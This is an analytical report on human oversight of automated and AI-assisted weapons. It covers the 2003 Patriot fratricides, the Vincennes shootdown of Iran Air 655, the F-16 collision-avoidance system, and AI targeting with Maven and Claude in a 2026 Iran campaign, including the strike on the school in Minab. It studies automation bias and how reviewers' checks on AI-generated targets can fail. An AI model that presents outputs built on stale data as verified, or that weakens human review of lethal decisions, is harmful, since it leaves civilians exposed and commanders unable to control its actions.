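A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, supports this sequence:

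1. The pilot began to descend. The Tornado's flight path now fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
2. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. They had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.
3. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit, so its crew didn't know.
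4. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had a minute, twice the duty officer's 30 seconds in the earlier example, but little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

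The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but not false alarms. The inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, had the crew waited. But a crew who wait for a real anti-radiation missile to change its path may die, so waiting longer is poor advice unless they can tell a missile from a misclassified aircraft.

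The American investigation also found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, and US officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the broad classification criteria, the training and the routes planners had given returning aircraft. The British list is more useful to a tester because it shows how many of the crew's possible checks had failed before the symbol appeared.

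### Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns, describes their solution in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

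According to The Register (2004), Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk on 2 April. Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference had produced the false track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could create such tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

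The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the crews should prepare. But their batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, but found and hit White's aircraft, killing him. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

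The commanders had improvised an approval step from a control meant for another purpose. "Ready" had meant that a launcher could fire, but under the new procedure it meant that the launcher would fire if there was a track on the screen. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A test with one crew and one false track might have exposed the problem in an afternoon, but the crews were at war and the procedure was at most ten days old.

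An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and had not done so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the reasoning hindsight bias. It is easy to see which evidence mattered after learning that the missile was chasing a friendly aircraft, but the director had seconds to find it among everything else. He did have a control that could have saved White, so this isn't a pure case of mismatch between authority and responsibility. However, the people who chose the automatic mode and the standby procedure had more time to think than he did.

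### How trust in Patriot grew

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 Iraq war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The panel also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

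To see why the mix of traffic matters, suppose a system detects every real missile and misclassifies one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile.

false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

share of alarms that are false = 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 31%

The system correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly sorties, yet nearly a third of its alarms are false. With 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, less than 0.5% of alarms would be false. Crews who had learned to trust alarms in a missile-heavy exercise would be badly wrong to do so over Kuwait, even with the same software. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the actual war targeted or hit friendly aircraft.

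This would have been hard to expose in live testing. Two wrongful shots in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, and a tester would need more than 61,000 friendly sorties without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that. After the war, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, called for simulators that present Patriot with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

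Some of the trouble was already known, however. The encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Hawley traces the trust problem back further. Patriot's engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be at risk. When Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance told crews not to use that mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the mode.

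In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. After the shootdowns, an investigator told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

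The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added another check on decisions to fire. Hawley still saw the old errors in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. He also noted that soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less hopeful about this because, like Bainbridge, he thinks people are poor monitors of automation. The Tornado case supports him, since that crew had control and used it as they had been taught. But he doesn't want crews to distrust automation altogether, because a crew that checked every missile in a mass attack would be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for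 crews to get permission, so the rule nearly took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because no more missiles came.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. Crews in the region also had American guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner received that label before anyone had studied it.

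The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14. An operator picked up a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and reported an F-14. The code appeared only once and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the range setting on his equipment didn't follow the airliner automatically. The airliner was sending a different code. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre questioned the F-14 label.

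Captain Will Rogers heard about the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. It was heading for his ship and didn't answer radio warnings. He got permission to shoot at 20 miles but held off, because the ship had detected no radar signals to confirm that it was a fighter. He kept most of his attention, and his large display, on the boats.

Reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until it was about 15 miles away. A petty officer then began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first wrong report, and all 290 people aboard the Airbus died. The aircraft was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

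Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner, and the hostile label and the short decision time were bigger problems.

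A medical team attributed the misreading to stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame fell on the operators rather than on Aegis. Crowe wrote that the system had worked as designed and recorded accurate data. But in the same memorandum he recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that designers find a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

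*Machine Failing* describes a similar request from more than a decade earlier. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued at Aegis's manufacturer, RCA, for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, during combat. Later researchers emphasized information overload and awkward displays more than the crew's expectations. Richard Pew, who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association, said that designers decide about automation when they define a system's basic architecture, and that they need better ways to include the operator at that stage.

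Whoever reported the descending altitude may not have imagined it. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction in which Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude of track 4474 would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. Someone may instead have read the shrinking distance as an altitude. Neither account is certain, but an alert when a track number changes and a clear separation of distance from height would be simple remedies.

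The Vincennes case therefore differs from the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew accepted the computer's wrong classification. Aboard Vincennes, the sensor data were largely right, but people relied on a wrong spoken report instead. Teaching crews to doubt the machine might have helped the Patriot battery but would have done little for an officer who had stopped looking at his readout. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a less authoritative account, says the crew of USS Sides, a frigate working with Vincennes, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. If so, people with a different display and under less pressure were able to read the situation correctly.

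### Army and Navy practice compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Patriot and Aegis to examine how organizations encourage people to over-rely on automation. Both systems have manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes that work in much the same way. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training emphasized rote drills. The Navy involved several sailors in identifying each aircraft, even in automatic mode, and a training manual warned them that identification equipment might be faulty.

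Kahn and colleagues conclude that each approach carries its own risk. Because the comparison holds the technology roughly constant, it shows that an arms buyer can learn little about how people will use a system from its modes alone. A person confirmed the engagement in some of the Patriot incidents, so the semi-automatic mode gave less protection than its name suggests.

The evidence for the Navy's side is weaker. The training manual dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988, and some of its caution may be a response to that disaster. It also instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the right electronic reply, which is close to the reasoning that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The study states that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, but Crowe wrote that nobody had ever claimed the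 system could identify types of aircraft. Aegis had recorded a climb and a transponder code, and people had to work out what the aircraft was.

The study also treats Vincennes as an example of bias against automation. That seems doubtful, because the officer who relied on his petty officer's shouts never looked at the computer's figure, so he did not reject it. The two services also fought different enemies 15 years apart, and they differ in too many ways for a few accidents to show which approach is safer. To compare them, researchers would need the number of correct and incorrect decisions under each approach, including those from the many uneventful nights.

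### What investigators look for

Accident records also can't show how often crews catch errors, because nobody convenes an inquiry when a crew correctly rejects a false missile track. They do show in detail how several small faults combined under real fear and fatigue, which no laboratory would be allowed to reproduce. Even the basic facts take time to establish. Crowe's first public account had the airliner diving outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

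The questions investigators ask also affect their conclusions. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards seldom examine how a system was designed, because they often consist of operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page Vincennes report names Rogers more than 70 times but never names RCA. *Machine Failing* instead blames a development process in which contractors hear from operators only when the design is nearly finished.

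That argument fits the missing altitude indicator well, but it explains less of the Tornado case, where missing radio equipment, missing codes and poor flight routes all contributed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an advocacy group that wants AI weapons certified before contracts are awarded, goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's record only partly supports this. Commanders changed the launch procedure within days, and the Army later changed the training and the chain of approval, but they couldn't easily change the automatic mode, which gave crews few chances to influence an engagement.

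The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the accident. Hawley's 1992 paper is one example. Another is a report on Aegis testing by Congress's auditors, which appeared three weeks after the airliner's loss but drew on interviews that ended in March. The auditors found that test crews could work out roughly when and from where a target would come. Such warnings should still be treated with some caution, because people tend to remember the ones that came true. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but weak at predicting when or how many.

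### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 has a record of successes as well as failures. Pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. In 2014 the US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed. The software continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

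Its designers worked to three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The software must not create a danger of its own, for example by pulling up because of bad sensor data.
2. Do not impede. It must not interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose.
3. Avoid collision.

Avoiding collisions comes last among the collision avoidance system's rules because pilots who were thrown about by needless recoveries would switch the system off, and it could then save nobody. To follow the second rule, the software waits until only about a second and a half remains for a successful recovery, later than almost any pilot would choose to wait. Some crashes still happen because designers left out interventions that might have prevented them but would have annoyed or endangered other pilots.

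The pilot can stop a recovery by holding a switch on the control stick. A startled pilot may not do this in time, which would make the override worthless under the earlier time check. This matters less than it would for an armed drone, because a needless pull-up is usually brief and leaves the aircraft higher than before, while a missile strike can't be undone. The software also steps in when the pilot may be unable to act, so requiring approval would defeat its purpose. Giving software the final action can therefore satisfy governability when the task is this narrow, because engineers can state exactly what the software should do, test it against maps and recorded flights, and leave the pilot in command the rest of the time.

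In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The software pulled the aircraft out from below 9,000 feet, and he regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and about as many aircraft. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept for an unconscious student but less certain for someone who might have pulled up a moment later.

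Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Nhut Ho and their colleagues studied whether pilots trusted the system. In 2016 they reported that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless interventions, recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would, and was shown to be reliable during training. First-year results from a longer study of operational F-16 pilots followed in 2017. These pilots generally trusted the system, kept a healthy scepticism about it, and gave weight to stories of colleagues it had saved. They didn't think an activation would damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

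F-16 pilots' trust in the software was closer to calibrated than trust in Patriot was at any time before 2003, for fairly clear reasons. The pilots could learn what the software did and when, and hear about real cases. They also had less to judge, because terrain does not have to be identified as friendly or hostile. But the findings come from interviews and surveys, not from records of how the pilots flew.

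Two results suggest that pilots' behaviour deserves a closer look. Novice pilots trusted the system about as much as veterans did but showed more potential for complacency. The longer study also found that a display cue showing that a recovery is approaching could change how pilots fly. They might use the cue to judge how low they can go, although the designers meant the system as a last resort. Squadrons could check for this by comparing recorded minimum heights on similar training flights before and after pilots got the cue.

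## AI targeting tools in war: what the 2026 Iran campaign shows

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting tool, is used while staff are still choosing what to attack, much earlier than Patriot or the F-16's collision software, which act in the last seconds before a launch or a crash. Palantir makes the software, and American forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon appears to have published no measurements of how Maven's operators performed in that campaign. Public information comes mostly from officials' speeches, testimony to Congress and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

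### What a Maven operator does

The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with drone video. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said analysts then often spent 16-hour days watching video for small signs of a threat. He said the first idea was to have software search the video and alert an analyst when it found something of interest. This worked, but analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens, so engineers embedded with the units and rebuilt the workflow.

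The present system combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In a video that Palantir posted in March, Stanley showed the software identifying possible targets and queuing them for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him as saying that people used to move these detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Lyngaas also reports that AI tools such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, have searched the data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

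A proposed target then goes through several reviews, traditionally involving intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. The table shows how the work has moved, according to these accounts.

| Task | Before | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Search drone video | Analysts | Software, which alerts analysts |
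| Carry detections from one system to the next | Staff, by hand | Software |
| Draft the target list and compare it with the operation's aims | Staff, in hours | Largely software, in minutes |
| Check that the intelligence on a site is current | Analysts | Analysts, though some staff expected Maven to do it |
| Approve the strike | Commanders, with legal advice | Commanders, with legal advice |

Replacing eight screens with one improves usability. The old arrangement was slow and tedious, but operators who had to copy a target from one system to another had an accidental chance to notice that something looked odd.

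### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's effect on staffing comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed its use of the system in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people in the corps could target as efficiently as a cell of some 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. She considered the 2003 cell the best in recent American history.

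The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it concerns efficiency. It doesn't show that 20 people checked their targets as carefully as 2,000 did. Some of the 2,000 presumably did work that software does better, such as retyping coordinates, but others may have been the only people who knew a particular town. A programme office that wants to repeat the reduction in staff would have to know which of those jobs disappeared.

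In the same corps's evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to an article in War on the Rocks. These results date from 2024 and are still the latest public test data. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. He gave no accuracy figures, though he may have newer results or may have been referring to other tasks.

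At 60% accuracy, the tool would be useful for pointing analysts to places worth examining, but dangerous if they approved its output without checking it. The staffing claim therefore has to be read alongside the accuracy figures, because a small cell can rely on a fast and rather inaccurate tool only if its members have time to reject a large share of what it produces.

### Targets, strikes and what each figure counts

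A figure of about 1,000 targets in 24 hours appears in three different claims about the Iran campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in that time. General Michael Kurilla, who led the command until 2025, described the capacity of a system his staff had built. In remarks quoted by Lyngaas, he said it could deal with over 1,000 targets every 24 hours and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran.

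The first claim is the best supported, because it comes from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were proposed by Maven. Some would have been on American target lists for years, and entering those into Maven is different from using it to find new ones.

The larger figure, 13,000, has a similar problem. Stanley's testimony, the most direct source, states that Maven and a second data system had "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks". War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data, gives 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Targets and strikes are different units, since two missiles may hit one building and one aircraft may attack several vehicles on a single flight. Unless each target was struck exactly once, at least one of these descriptions is imprecise. Neither description gives the number of targets commanders rejected.

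Stanley's claims about speed also vary. In his statement, he says in one place that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. Bloomberg's sources said that the time needed to prepare target lists fell from hours to several minutes. All three claims could be true if they describe different steps. As with the planning speeds in the DASH trials, none includes a figure for how long a person looked at a target before approving it.

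### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day is

86,400 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds per target.

Critics can easily turn this into a claim that officers had 86 seconds to judge each target, which doesn't follow. The figure is an average interval between targets. The time available for each review also depends on how many teams work at once and when they start:

time per target = number of teams × total time available ÷ number of targets

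The table applies this to 1,000 targets. The numbers of teams are invented, because the real ones are secret.

| Teams at work at any moment | All reviews on the day itself | Reviews spread over the ten days before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 12 hours |

The range runs from just over a minute to half a day, so the headline rate reveals almost nothing about the quality of review. (Keeping 50 teams at work around the clock would take 150 teams on eight-hour shifts, which may be more than a headquarters has.)

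The average also mixes different kinds of target. Staff can study a naval base for months, but a mobile missile launcher may be gone within the hour. If 900 of the 1,000 targets were fixed sites that staff had reviewed in advance, the remaining 100 would have come up once every 14 minutes on average. If only 100 were fixed sites reviewed in advance, staff would have been under far more pressure.

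The pace was slower over the whole campaign, at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day and one every four minutes. Project Maven has also claimed 5,000 in a single day, according to War on the Rocks, or one every 17 seconds. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. By the reviewer-load formula used earlier for the duty officer, 90-second reviews at that rate would take 25 people with no other duties. A large headquarters could find that many, but 90 seconds may not be enough to judge a target, and it probably isn't for a building that has changed hands.

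### Records that would settle whether review was adequate

Maven's logs and the command's duty rosters probably hold much of what an outside reviewer would need:

- Staffing: how many people reviewed targets on each shift, what other duties they had, and how many had worked on that region before.
- Review times: how long each reviewer had a target open, separately for fixed and mobile targets, and whether they opened the underlying imagery.
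- Rejection rates: what share of proposals each stage of review sent back, and whether that share fell as the pace rose.
- Errors caught: how many wrong targets reviewers found, at which stage, and how many came to light only after a strike.

The last figure matters most and is the hardest to get. A rejection rate of 2% could mean that the list was accurate or that reviewers approved targets without checking them. To find out which, the command could ask analysts who hadn't seen the original decisions to re-examine a random sample of approved targets. If they checked 100 of the 1,000 and found no mistakes, the full list could still contain nearly 30 wrong targets, at the 95% upper confidence bound. Even one mistake in the sample would justify checking the rest.

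Congress doesn't seem to have these figures, and NOTUS ran the headline *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. For some operations the records may not exist. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, and replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. If that is right, the department cannot calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes, because it can't identify them.

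### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century by number of children killed.

Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (Sputnik, 2026) gives 168 dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and cites Iranian television. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media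 for a figure of 168 children, but this is probably the total death toll rather than the number of children.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

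The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. In commercial satellite images, it appears to have been fully separated from the base by 2017, with walls and its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. In February 2026, that database still listed the site as a military facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

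The 86-second figure therefore does little to explain this mistake. The building was a fixed target, and analysts had plenty of time to correct the record. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. But an officer who spent an hour on a file that contained only the old classification might well have approved the target too. The officer needed a second source, such as the 2018 image or the analyst's note from 2019.

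### Whether AI contributed

No public evidence shows that an AI component selected the Minab school or gave a wrong output about the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school.

Anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry made a narrower claim to Bloomberg, that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, alongside old intelligence, the rush and cuts to civilian-protection staff. They said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The officials may be right, but outsiders cannot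 check their account against the inquiry's evidence, and Palantir has a commercial interest in its own version.

If the officials are right, this was a failure of function allocation and of operators' mental models, and the software could have worked exactly as its makers intended. The failure would resemble the gap in the duty officer's table, where no one was assigned to notice that the tool had degraded. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often come to believe otherwise. A tester could have easily discovered that belief by asking 20 operators whether Maven would warn them about a ten-year-old classification.

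After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. They are a sensible addition, but officers may come to rely on them too much. The command should test them by planting some outdated records and counting how many they miss.

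By then, Hegseth had cut one human safeguard, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources. These teams map where civilians live and work and propose less risky ways to strike. Their reviews were never compulsory but had become routine, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is more than 12 working weeks for one person and just over one week for a team of ten. Bloomberg's reporters thought it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the Minab site.

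### An unpublished report

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation was continuing. The elections were on 3 November, and no report appears to have been published by early December.

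The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could still delay, because it decides when the investigation is complete. Iran has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

### Human decisions and the approval button

The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. In testimony quoted by Lyngaas, Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said that AI was not making lethal decisions. Cooper has also said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. A Pentagon official told CNN in a statement that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

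Nothing public about Minab contradicts this claim, and it may well be true of the whole campaign. But it is only about who had authority. If people approved the strike on the school, their approval did not protect the children there, and the officials' account suggests that they lacked the information that would have led them to refuse. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output drawn from it. This is a better question because the answer depends on what the operator could see.

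Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing on 16 September similarly told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A record that somebody pressed an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. The Pentagon would have to show that approvers had independent information and time to use it, and that they did reject bad targets.

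In July, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would write some of this into law. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would make the Pentagon identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a lethal use of AI. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Naming people in advance is useful for the same reason as an allocation table. But the second-source rule might not have saved the school, because the old database entry was itself a non-AI source that a commander could have cited in good faith. A stronger rule would require a second source that is recent and doesn't derive from the first.

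### From one tool to a network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field more advanced AI for battle management and targeting. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, Stanley describes "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders faster access to better information while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. An agent here is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. The headline *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) indicates the speed the Pentagon wants. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include one on agents, and has not reported their status since.

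A Maven operator can look at a detection, open the image behind it and either pass the detection on or stop it. In a network of AI agents, one agent might find the site, a second look up what it is, a third choose the weapon and a fourth write the summary. The commander would see a finished option, and the operator would have fewer natural points to step in. Errors could also compound, as with the chained tools in the Air Force's 2026 trials.

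Agents could also help with the problem that Minab exposed. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they wanted more automation for this reason, such as a tool that compares targets with public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. An agent could check 1,000 sites against a commercial map without fatigue. This would be useful as long as the agent used different data from the agents it was checking. Four agents that consulted the same outdated database would produce matching results, and an operator might mistake the match for confirmation.

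Unlike the user of a single tool, the operator would need a record of which agent contributed each fact, from which source and of what date. The operator would also need a way to stop one agent without stopping the rest, since an officer who can only shut down the whole network will hesitate to do it in the middle of a battle. The agents may run on different models. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, so operators may have to learn the typical errors of several models at once.

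The on-the-loop systems anticipated in the April targeting doctrine would make stopping even more urgent. If an officer withdraws a target after three agents have built it into their plans, all three plans have to change. Testers should measure the time from the withdrawal to the last plan's change.
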